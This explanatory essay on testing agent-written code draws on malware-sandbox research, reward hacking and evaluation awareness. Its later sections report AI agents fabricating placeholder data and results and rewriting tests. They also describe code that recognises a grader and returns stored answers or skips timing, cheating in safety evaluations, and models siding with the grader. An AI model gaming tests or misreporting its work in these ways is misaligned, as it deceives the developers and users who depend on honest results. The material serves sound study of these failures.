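"Temporal Search: Detecting Hidden Malware Timebombs with Virtual Machines" proposes finding the date on which malware is set to act by examining the program instead of waiting for that date. The system runs a virtual machine at slightly different speeds and looks for values in memory that change faster or slower to match, since these are probably timers. Analysts can then search the code for conditions that depend on those timers. Knowing the date in advance gives defenders time to prepare. Analysts worked out months ahead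 that the Sober.X worm would start fetching new instructions on 6 January 2006, and the companies running the web servers blocked the addresses it would use.

### The two-minute rule

Before 2021, researchers who ran malware in sandboxes let it run for between 30 seconds and an hour, and rarely explained their choice. To provide a better basis for that choice, Küchler and colleagues ran about 86,000 malicious and 14,000 harmless Windows programs for up to 15 minutes each. They collected the programs from VirusTotal between November 2019 and May 2020, taking the malicious ones on the day they first appeared there. They recorded system calls and basic blocks, which are short stretches of code that always run from beginning to end. They excluded about a tenth of the programs, which did too little to count as having run properly.

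Most of the rest ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten. Across all samples, 98% of the blocks that ever ran had done so within the first two minutes. Longer runs produced many more system calls, but almost all of these came from code that had already run, as when ransomware encrypts one file after another. The extra data also didn't help a classifier identify malware. It scored 0.968 with one minute of data and 0.965 with five, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Küchler and colleagues concluded that two minutes, adjusted for the sandbox's slowdown, is enough to classify most fresh malware.

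The 98% is the share of the blocks executed within 15 minutes that had already run by minute two, for the same program in the same sandbox. A block that never runs because it needs a date in March or a file the sandbox doesn't have is left out of both counts, so it doesn't lower the figure. Küchler and colleagues also compared the blocks executed within 15 minutes with all the code they could find in each program's memory. A run typically exposed between 10% and 40% of that code, with an average of about 22%. Much of the rest is probably harmless, such as error handling and unused features, and harmless programs reached only 24%. But the study cannot show what the unexecuted code would have done.

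Blackmoon, one of the malware families in the study, steals banking details by inserting code into certain programs. None of those programs was running in the sandbox, so Blackmoon quit after a short time. Its runs look finished in the data, and a longer time limit would have changed nothing.

How long an analysis should run also depends on what the analyst wants to see. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with hour-long runs, in which the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network addresses the malware contacted. A program can contact a new address using code it has already run, so counting newly executed blocks of code would miss most of the later contacts.

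Other researchers have adopted the two-minute figure with varying care. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) describes five-minute runs, equivalent to about two minutes and twenty seconds without the sandbox's slowdown. The study aimed to catalogue evasion techniques, which its researchers expected to find in the first seconds. *MLRan* (2025), which presents a collection of ransomware recordings, calls 120 seconds optimal for capturing malicious behaviour, but also warns that ransomware uses long sleeps and stalling to outlast the analysis. Küchler and colleagues themselves recommended updating the figure regularly.

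In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model of rare events to estimate the chance that a longer run would still reveal something new. It was 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five. Higher Education Press' summary of the study, *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (2026), reports that the chance was still 5.6% after ten minutes and that the researchers recommend stopping after three to five. That makes sense for a company with thousands of samples waiting. Someone deciding whether to give a single program access to customer data may not want to accept even the ten-minute chance of about one in eighteen, and the estimate leaves out behaviour that no run triggered.

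### Time in agent-written code

Harmless programs also delay some actions. A billing job may run only on the last day of the month. A program that can't reach a server may wait longer before each new attempt, a cache may return old answers until they expire, and a login token may work for an hour and then stop. Date calculations can be correct for years and fail on 29 February. A short sandbox run will miss all of these, whoever wrote the code. A delay in agent-written code is therefore no reason to suspect it. Even for malware, MITRE ATT&CK's *Multi-Platform Detection Strategy for T1678* (2025) leaves defenders to choose the delay length that separates harmless scripts from evasive ones.

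Moving the clock forward works better here than it does against malware, because a program that isn't built to evade analysis won't check for a false clock. The developers also have the source code, so they can make the program read the time from a component that their tests control. They can then test the end of a month or the expiry of a token in seconds.

A program can also fail in a test because its clocks disagree. If a test moves the application's clock a month ahead but leaves the database's clock alone, the application may reject valid tokens or treat new records as old. The developers then waste time on a fault that exists only in the test, or get used to ignoring such failures. All the clocks the program relies on have to move together, and if an outside service keeps its own time, the test needs a stand-in for it.

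Developers can use the Kama Sutra worm as a guide when choosing which times to test. Suppose an agent writes a reporting service that reads the date once, when it starts, and puts that date on every daily report. Tests that start the service afresh on ten different dates will all pass. A test will expose the mistake only if it starts the service before midnight and keeps it running into the next day. A test that moves the clock straight from January to March may skip a job due at the end of January. Developers need to vary both the starting date and how long the program has been running, and to let it run through the moments when something is due.

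Some faults depend on how much work a program has done, and moving the clock forward by 30 days does not produce 30 days of requests. A service that fails to release a little memory after each request may run for weeks before it crashes, and its log files may take months to fill a disk. Because the service executes the same code throughout, the count of new code blocks would level off in the first few minutes, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the test was complete. Finding such faults takes a long run or a large volume of simulated requests.

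The evidence for the two-minute rule therefore doesn't extend to long-running services. The harmless programs in Küchler's study had run lengths very similar to those of the malware, but they were Windows files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal. The researchers suspect that many of the shortest runs were installers, which finish their work and exit. The program's own schedule, including its longest timer and the lifetime of its tokens, is a better guide to how long a test should run.

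Deliberate stalling is less of a concern with agent-written code than with malware, but code can also stall by accident. Detailed logging can slow a program so much that the test times out before reaching the code that needs testing. If the test system only checks for errors, it may count that run as clean. Developers should record the run as unfinished and repeat it with less logging, much as HASTEN does in passive mode.

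## Which of these behaviours appear in agent-written code by accident?

Harmless programs also read the clock, count processors and check how much memory a computer has. A tester who treats these checks as warning signs needs to know how common they are in ordinary software. The best evidence comes from *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, in which Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs, including a control group of harmless ones.

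### Evasion techniques in harmless programs

Maffia and colleagues built a tool that recognises 53 known evasion techniques in a running program. For 17 of them it also gives the program a false answer, because malware that detected the sandbox at its first check might quit before making any others.

The programs included 20,000 malware samples from each year from 2016 to 2020, 69,700 samples from 697 malware families, and 3,769 samples from targeted attacks. The other 9,871 were harmless programs from Chocolatey, a service that distributes Windows software. The researchers counted a program as evasive if it used at least one evasion technique, regardless of why.

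| Group | Programs that started | Share of these that used a technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware from 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% |
| Malware sorted by family, 2020–21 | 59,468 | 42.1% |
| Malware from targeted attacks | 3,601 | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 4,905 | 8.4% |

About half of the harmless programs never started, because they needed libraries that a normal installation would have supplied. The 8.4% that were evasive are about 410 of the 4,905 that did start. Only 52% of those 4,905 made at least 50 requests to the operating system, the study's threshold for an active program, and a program that stops early has fewer chances to check anything. Programs that were both active and evasive made up 8.0% of those that started, or about 15% of the active ones. Nearly all the malware was active, so counting only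 active programs hardly changes its rate. The collection also contains few commercial programs such as games, which often include anti-debugging checks. For both reasons, 8.4% is probably too low for harmless software in general.

Anti-debugging accounted for much of the rise in malware between 2016 and 2020, while checks for virtual machines declined. Among recent evasive samples, about 80% checked for a debugger and about 20% for a virtual machine. A check for one brand of virtual machine was the most common technique in 2016 and 2017 but was no longer in the top 20 by 2020. Maffia and colleagues suspect the decline is due to the spread of virtual machines in business, which Garfinkel and colleagues had predicted.

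### Four checks that say little

These figures leave out the four most common checks. In every group, including the harmless programs, more than 55% of samples checked how long ago the computer last started, and more than 50% checked whether the processor reports a virtual machine. More than 20% checked the position of the mouse pointer, and more than 20% checked the number of processors.

The researchers excluded them after an experiment on 10,000 malware samples that used at least one of the ten most common techniques. They ran each sample twice, once with an answer that hid the sandbox and once with an answer that could give it away. They compared the techniques used in each run and the sample's visible actions, such as writing files or connecting to the network. If a sample used the answer to evade analysis, the two runs should have differed. For the four most common checks, the runs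 matched in about 92% of cases.

The other six techniques gave different results. The two runs matched only 4% of the time when a sample looked for a debugger, and 6% when it made a precise timing check. Checks of disk space and memory fell in between, at 33% and 26%. Maffia and colleagues kept those two in the count but called them a grey area.

To understand the four, they examined some of the harmless programs by hand. The programs used the time since start-up to estimate how long a task would take, or to detect that the user had gone away. They used the pointer's position to open a menu in the right place, and the number of processors to plan parallel work. Microsoft's C++ compiler adds the processor query to a program's start-up code, so a program can make this check without its programmer knowing.

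The timing of a check is no better for telling malware from harmless programs. Most evasive malware checks its surroundings before acting, but 64% of the evasive harmless programs made their first check in the first tenth of the run, compared with 47% of the malware. The number of checks doesn't separate the groups well either, since the median was one technique per evasive program in every group.

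### What a warning is worth

Suppose a company tests 100,000 agent-written programs, and 1 in 1,000 (an invented proportion) deliberately hides some behaviour that depends on the environment. The company's detector flags 40% of the programs that hide behaviour, the rate for malware from 2020, and 8.4% of the rest, the rate for harmless programs. Both rates come from Windows software that people wrote, and agent-written code may differ.

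| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately conditional | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All other programs | 8,392 | 91,508 | 99,900 |
| Total | 8,432 | 91,568 | 100,000 |

Only 40 of the 8,432 flagged programs, about 1 in 211, are deliberately conditional. Reviewing each flag for 15 minutes would take about 2,100 hours, roughly a working year, and would still miss the 60 deliberately conditional programs that the detector did not flag. If the detector flagged all harmless programs at the 15% rate for active ones, about 1 flag in 380 would be correct.

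A flag multiplies the odds that a program is deliberately conditional by 40 ÷ 8.4, or about 4.8, whatever the odds were before. If 1 program in 10 were deliberately conditional, perhaps because the files came from a suspicious source, about a third of the flags would be correct. Malware analysts often see rates closer to this, so the same detector is more useful to them than to a developer checking everyday code.

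The example counts 8,392 programs as false alarms only because they are not evidence of intent. Some of them may still behave differently after release because of a mistake.

### Ordinary reasons to behave differently

The table lists five features that commonly differ between a sandbox and a release server, with an example of how each difference can affect a non-malicious program.

| Feature | In the sandbox | After release |
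| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of processors | There are one or two, so the program starts few parallel workers | Dozens of workers run at once and overwrite each other's results or use up the memory |
| Debug or test setting | It is on, so the program skips the login page | It is off, and the login code runs for the first time |
| Response times | Every service is on the same machine and answers at once | A distant service is slow, and the program waits forever or gives up too early |
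| Credentials | They are missing, so the program skips the step that needs them | They are present, and the program sends its first real emails or payments |
| Network | It is blocked, so the program uses placeholder data | Real data arrives in a form that no test covered |

No study appears to have measured how often agent-written code contains the first of these faults, and the evidence on settings, timeouts and credentials is thin. The closest evidence on settings comes from *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), which classifies 170 security failures in agent-written code that tests had not revealed. In nine of them (5.3%), the code might look secure on its own, but its security depended on deployment conditions that the task had not specified. In four (2.4%), the agent had kept an insecure setting from the code it was given. These are shares of known failures, so they don't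 show how many programs have such a problem.

### Missing software

Researchers have better data on another accidental cause, software the agent wrongly assumes is already installed. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 tasks in each of four programming languages. They told the agent that the program would run on a clean machine with only the language's basic tools, and asked it to list all dependencies, the outside packages the program needs. They then ran each program in a new container that matched this description. If it failed, they gave the agent the error message and let it try again, up to ten times.

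The share of programs that worked on the first attempt ranged from 18% for Claude Code in Java to 96% for the same agent in JavaScript. After repairs, at least 94% of programs worked for every combination of agent and language. In C++, 28 of Claude Code's 32 initial failures occurred because it wrongly assumed that a system library would be present. The same assumption caused five of Codex's 28 failures and none of Gemini's ten. The agents repaired all 33 of these programs once they had an error message with the missing library's name.

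Vangala and Malik also had Claude Code do every task three times, in a new conversation each time. It never produced the same list of dependencies all three times. On average, two lists for the same task shared between 7% and 14% of their packages, depending on the language. A reviewer who has checked the security of one version therefore knows little about the packages in the next, even if both pass the same tests.

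The success rates depend heavily on the tasks and prompts. In an earlier study of 300 projects, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) found that 80% of Claude Code's Java projects and all of Gemini's Python projects ran as delivered. The corresponding figures in the 2026 study were 18% and 32%. Both agents are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. The later study used different tasks and asked for exact versions of all packages, including those that other packages needed, which gives an agent more to get wrong.

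The earlier study also shows that a program can fail on a clean machine for reasons that have little to do with the machine. Of the 95 projects that didn't fully work as delivered, Vangala and colleagues attributed 50 to bugs in the code, ten to missing dependencies and four to conflicts with the system. Some of the bugs were wrong assumptions about where files would be, so failures caused by the code can't be sharply separated from those caused by the machine. Of all 300 projects, 14 ran but needed a database or another outside service to work fully. The 2026 study excluded tasks that needed outside services or credentials, so it can't show what agents do when these are missing.

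A missing library is easy to deal with if it stops the program in the sandbox. But an agent often installs software while it works, so its program runs there and then fails on a server that lacks the same software. Running the finished program in a new copy of the release environment should reveal the missing software.

Repair can also hide a difference between environments, because the agent changes the program until it runs in the one that produced the error. Adding a missing library to the list of dependencies makes the program more portable. But if the network is blocked, the quickest way to get a successful run may be to remove the program's need for it, and the program will then pass its test without doing its job.

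### Errors that leave no trace

Programs can also continue after an error without reporting it. Many languages let a programmer specify what should happen if a block of code fails. A broad exception handler catches almost every kind of error in the block, including ones the programmer didn't think of. If the handler does nothing, the program continues as if the block had worked.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for problems in 302,579 changes that five AI coding assistants made to public projects. They ran automated code checkers on the files before and after each change and counted the new problems. Broad exception handlers were the most common, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the problems in Python code.

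In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code added a block that loaded data from a file and ignored every error. If the file was missing, damaged or unreadable, the program would continue without the data. The block also didn't specify the file's text encoding, so the program would use the computer's default, which varies between systems. A file with accented letters could load correctly in the sandbox but fail on a server with another default, and the program would continue without reporting an error. The project fixed the error handling within hours. In December 2024, the assistant Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, and it was still there when the researchers checked the latest version. A test would reveal the fault only if the remote service failed to answer during the run.

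Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of human-written changes, so their study doesn't show that AI assistants handle errors worse than people do. The assistants' changes removed slightly more maintainability problems (439,817) than they added (432,748), and this category includes broad handlers. Some broad handlers are reasonable, such as one that keeps a server running after a bad request. A manual check of 99 reported problems of all kinds suggested that about 86% were real.

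Tests rarely run the error-handling code that agents write. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) checked which lines added by agents ran during tests. In Python, tests missed 81% of the lines inside error-handling blocks and 82% of the statements that report an error. They also missed most other Python code, including 63% of assignments, so error handling was only somewhat worse. The gap was much larger in Java, where tests missed 86% of the lines in error-handling blocks but only 16% of assignments, though the error-handling figure is based on just 43 lines.

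### Placeholder data

A silent fallback is a substitute that a program uses, without reporting it, when something it needs is missing. Placeholder data is the most worrying kind because the output can look complete. Suppose an agent writes an invoicing program that downloads exchange rates, but the sandbox blocks the network. The agent adds invented rates so that it can test the rest of the program. The sandbox run then tests the calculation but not the download. If the invented rates stay in the program, it may use them months after release, when the rate service is down for an hour, and send invoices with the wrong amounts.

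Researchers have mostly seen agents do this in experiments where the agent also reports a result. *MLR-Bench* (2025) tests agents on machine-learning research. In eight of ten tasks that Claude Code carried out, the results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. When an experiment wouldn't run, the agent tended to generate substitute results, even when it was instructed not to. The benchmark has 201 tasks, but its experiments mainly use ten of them, as the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out. That is a small sample, and the agents of early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

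*DeltaML-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which an environment fault led an agent to invent data. The agent had to improve a model's score on a given dataset, but PyTorch, the library it needed, hung whenever a program tried to load it. After confirming that other programs still ran, the agent wrote one without PyTorch that generated random data centred on the score it was supposed to beat, and adjusted values that the task's checks would read. The benchmark classifies this as specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. Although the library fault was accidental, the agent's response was hardly an honest mistake, and training that rewards a model for passing tests may encourage such responses.

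Agents seem less likely to invent things when a failure is obvious, at least when they are answering questions. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents that asked a tool for a value made one up in at most 1.2% of cases when the tool reported an error or a timeout. When the tool reported success but withheld the value, they made one up in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on the prompt. For other silent faults, such as corrupted or outdated data, the rates were between 3.5% and 24.4%.

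*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with higher rates for obvious failures. Agents invented an answer in 11% to 15% of cases when a tool refused permission or asked for a login, and more often when it returned partial data. The paper's explanation is that agents can't mistake a refusal for data, whereas partial data looks plausible enough to use. Agents also have trouble recovering from empty results. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 of 192 runs ended with a service returning no records. The agent tried a different search term in only 11 of the 94, and none of these attempts found anything, because the agent was guessing at terms the service had never shown it.

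These three studies concern the answers agents give, and the programs agents write may not follow the same pattern. In the PyTorch case, the agent invented data even though the failure was obvious. Still, the results favour a sandbox that returns a clear error when it blocks a request. If the sandbox fakes replies instead, as some malware sandboxes do, a coding agent could mistake them for real data and write its program to fit them.

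### Tests that pass only sometimes

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code, a sign that the test or the program depends on something that varies even within one environment. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, had GPT-4o and a large Mistral model write new tests for four database systems. They ran each test 30 times and found 115 flaky ones among about 342,000 that passed. The flaky share varied with the database and the model but never exceeded 0.71%, compared with at most 0.61% among the existing tests.

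In 72 of the 115 tests, the model assumed that results would arrive in a certain order when the database didn't guarantee one. Nine involved parallel work and two involved time. The models also copied flaws from the surrounding code. When the researchers added a randomly failing check to the existing tests, it reappeared in about two-thirds of the new tests for one database and half for another.

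These low rates don't show that the tests would behave consistently on different machines. Berndt and colleagues deliberately kept the environment the same, with a fixed amount of computing power for each C++ test, so they expected to miss most failures that depend on a machine's resources. Eight SQLite tests written before the experiment still failed this way, because each needed ten threads at once while the researchers were running many tests in parallel.

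Thirty runs can also miss rare failures. If a test fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 30 runs is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰. This chance is about 99% for a test that fails 15% of the time, but only 26% for one that fails 1% of the time. Developers often rerun a failed test and accept the result if it passes, which makes such faults easier to miss.

### What the program does with the answer

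An environment check is good evidence that a program's behaviour may depend on the feature it reads, but weak evidence of intent, because benign programs read the same features for ordinary reasons. It is more useful to look at what the program does with the result. Maffia and colleagues essentially tested this by changing the result and looking for a change in behaviour.

Suppose two programs read the number of processors, one to decide how many workers to start and the other to decide whether to upload a folder. A detector that looks only for that check would flag both or neither. But the first program needs a test with many workers, while the second needs an explanation, since the number of processors has no obvious bearing on whether to upload a folder.

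In source code, a reviewer can often follow a value from the line that reads it to the decision that uses it. If the decision affects only speed or window layout, a mistake will usually do limited harm. The decision deserves much more attention if it determines which data the program changes, which addresses it contacts, or whether it checks a user's permissions. This applies to honest mistakes too, since a clean-up script that deletes the wrong folder does the same damage whether or not the agent intended it.

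A careless exception handler can change a program's behaviour as silently as a deliberately hidden branch, so the silence doesn't prove bad intent. Developers can make the two easier to tell apart by requiring agent-written programs to stop with a clear error when a setting, credential or service is missing, and by keeping placeholder data in the test files. A silent change of behaviour would then break a stated rule and give a reviewer a reason to investigate. Under this rule, more sandbox runs will end in an error, and developers will have to supply a stand-in for each missing service before they can test the rest of the program.

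## Do models trained to pass tests write code that recognises tests?

Developers train coding models partly by rewarding them for writing programs that pass automated tests. A program that passes without doing the task earns the same reward, so a model can learn to write code that works only when tested. Researchers call this reward hacking. Some of these programs check for signs of a test, much as evasive malware checks for signs of a sandbox.

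### How training rewards shortcuts

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests. NIST, the US standards agency, observes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they used reinforcement learning for complex software tasks.

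Suppose a model finds a real solution to a hard task in 2% of its attempts and a shortcut in 6%. Both pass the tests and earn the same reward, so three out of four rewarded attempts are shortcuts, and training makes shortcuts more common. This can happen even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a shortcut that a model could take without any strategy. The model was learning to write programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and practised on KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for faster versions of existing calculations. KernelBench ran its own reference solution first, and the model's program then reused the same memory, which still held the correct answer. A program that calculated only part of the output could pass because the rest was already there. The researchers fixed this by running the model's program first.

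Another flaw in KernelBench was that it timed only the main queue of work on the graphics processor. In an early training run for *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) moved work to queues that the benchmark didn't time, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times.

The habit also appears outside training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models on coding and other tasks and found that all of them exploited flaws in the task specifications. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased the rate of exploitation.

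### Fixed answers, tampering and grader checks

A program with fixed answers returns the expected results for the test inputs but can't work out the results for other inputs. Tampering means changing the tests, the scoring code or the timer so that they report success. A grader check looks for signs that a test is running and makes the program act differently if it finds them.

Only a grader check resembles malware's fingerprinting, because it makes the program's behaviour depend on its environment. Fixed answers depend on the input, so new inputs will usually expose them. Running an untouched copy of the tests defeats much of the tampering. A grader check can still work despite both measures, because the program is still running under a test.

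### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat when tests contradict the instructions. They made two versions of each task from two existing benchmarks. In one they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they added a check that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any program that passed had therefore violated the instructions.

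GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic repair tasks on large software projects when one answer had been changed, and 54% when the checks conflicted. It passed only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems with one changed answer. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the results.

Another model sorted the successful attempts by method. On the software projects with conflicting checks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, each in more than 14% of cases: changing tests, altering how the program compared values, making it give different answers to repeated calls, and writing special cases for the tests.

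In one task, a test required a database function to return two different results for the same settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that recognised the test's settings, counted the calls made with them and returned a different result on the second call. The function would behave normally for users with other settings. This code is structured like a hidden branch, but the model named the test in a comment beside it, so a reviewer would have found it easily.

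These rates are probably much higher than in everyday work, because the tasks offered no honest way to pass. In some passes, the model may also have been confused about whether to trust the test or the description. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one violation as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task.

### GPU programs that looked for their test

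METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast GPU program and described the result in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The program searched the running test software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the function that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. If the program couldn't find the answer, it did the real calculation. A comment in the code explained all of this.

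This is a grader check, but it reverses the usual pattern in malware because the program cheats under test and does the work elsewhere. A user would mainly lose the promised speed. As a side effect, the program leaves the waiting function disabled after the real calculation, so other code in the same process would no longer wait for the graphics processor when it needed to.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one task. This is possibly because the RE-Bench tasks showed the model the entire scoring function, though they were also harder and used different supporting software. METR knew of only one comparable case among people who attempted its tasks, even though they were paid more for better scores.

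*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program by GPT-5.5 that recognised the test from the dimensions of its input. The task was to replace negative numbers with zero and leave all others unchanged. KernelBench's test data contained no negative numbers, so returning the input unchanged gave the right answer. The program skipped the calculation only when the input had the same dimensions as the test data, and otherwise calculated the result correctly. It appeared to be 374 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version.

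After release, the program would give wrong results for any data with those dimensions that included negative numbers. It works properly on data with other dimensions, so testing with those would not reveal the fault. Zhang and colleagues exposed the fault by keeping the dimensions and changing the numbers.

NVIDIA's researchers saw a wider range of such tricks when they had agents optimise code for the 235 problems in their own benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). They report flagging 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some programs calculated the answer during the correctness check, stored it and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. Others replaced the timing function or moved work to where the timer didn't measure it.

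One of these cases could have been an accident. The program recorded a series of GPU operations to replay later. The first run gave the right answer, but the timed replays did nothing because the recording had left out the calculation. Lin and colleagues class this as an exploit, but a programmer who misunderstood the recording feature could have written the same code.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

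The best-known program outside malware that recognised when it was being tested ran in Volkswagen diesel cars. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a standard driving schedule. The software compared the car's driving with that schedule and kept the emissions controls fully active only while the two matched. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its vehicles used the software, according to Scientific American.

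Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the software in *How They Did It* (2017). They argue that regulators gave manufacturers an opportunity to cheat by standardising the test and treating the car as a black box, measuring its exhaust without examining its code. Manufacturers also had a motive, because diesel engines sometimes have to sacrifice performance or efficiency to meet emissions rules (UC San Diego, *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*).

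Volkswagen deliberately built cars that detected tests, but cars without a secret test detector can also do well in the laboratory and badly on the road. According to the University of Michigan, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road after the scandal. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. The other carmakers had not hidden the software that reduced emissions controls, and they argued that it qualified for exemptions. Some exemptions are legitimate, such as those for steep climbs.

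Similarly, a large gap between a program's test results and its performance after release doesn't prove that the program recognised the test, because any fixed test that the designer knows in advance favours designs that suit it. The road tests exposed the gap in both kinds of car because they didn't follow the laboratory schedule.

### Cheating rates in 2026

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR's main measurement is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make this estimate unreliable. It was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

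The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where models had to find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it took a shortcut is a poor check.

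It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, while AISI found no clear trend and suggests that the details of each model's training matter more. Anthropic's newer models have improved on one test, which uses impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate as 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

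OpenAI reports a larger improvement on a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in testing doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

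These figures come from different tasks and use different definitions of cheating, so they can't be ranked against each other. They also combine grader checks with many other kinds of cheating, so they don't show how often an agent will write a program that looks for signs of a test.

### Siding with the grader

When a grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader writes the same code as one that tries to satisfy users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these motives by giving models false beliefs about what the grader and users want.

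Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader preferred one coding style and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and examined the style of the code.

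Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of programs with style f when the grader supposedly prefers f and the developer prefers the alternative. The measure is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f),

which is positive if the model tends to side with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the shares to log-odds, so that styles a model already used almost always or almost never would not distort the result.

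They applied the method to four versions of o3, taken before any safety training from different stages of one run meant to improve the model's capabilities. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

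Another experiment was about honesty instead of style. The model could complete a coding task only by promising a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool and then breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
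| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the earlier one if it believes that the grader rewards honesty, but far less honest if it believes the opposite. A test that rewards honesty would therefore overstate how honest it is.

Training a model to cheat on tests also made it side more with the grader. The average gap for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

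The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they may not apply to the released model. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that differences between the invented documents could have favoured one party in ways they didn't notice. Still, they measured the code itself and found that it changed with the model's beliefs about its grader.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can respond to signs of a test without writing code that checks for them. It might write careful code when its context, which includes the prompt, files and available tools, looks like an evaluation, and careless code when the context looks like routine work. Each program could behave the same way in every environment, so reading or running just one of them would not reveal that the model writes differently when it appears to be tested.

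This matters less if a team tests the same program it will release, because the program doesn't change after the model writes it. The risk arises when a team judges a model by its performance in an evaluation and then checks the model's later programs less thoroughly.

Much of the evidence on whether models recognise evaluations comes from what they write in their reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model phrases them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the safety company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested.

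Fewer comments could mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

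It is also hard to say exactly what a model has recognised. In an example from OpenAI, a model speculated about how its answer would be scored and called its situation both an evaluation and a training environment. Models can also guess wrong. Forkast describes a set of samples in which GPT-5.6 Sol completely misidentified what the test measured about 70% of the time.

Earlier work from 2025, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, found that some versions of o3 often searched for the grading script and read it. It also found that training against bad behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

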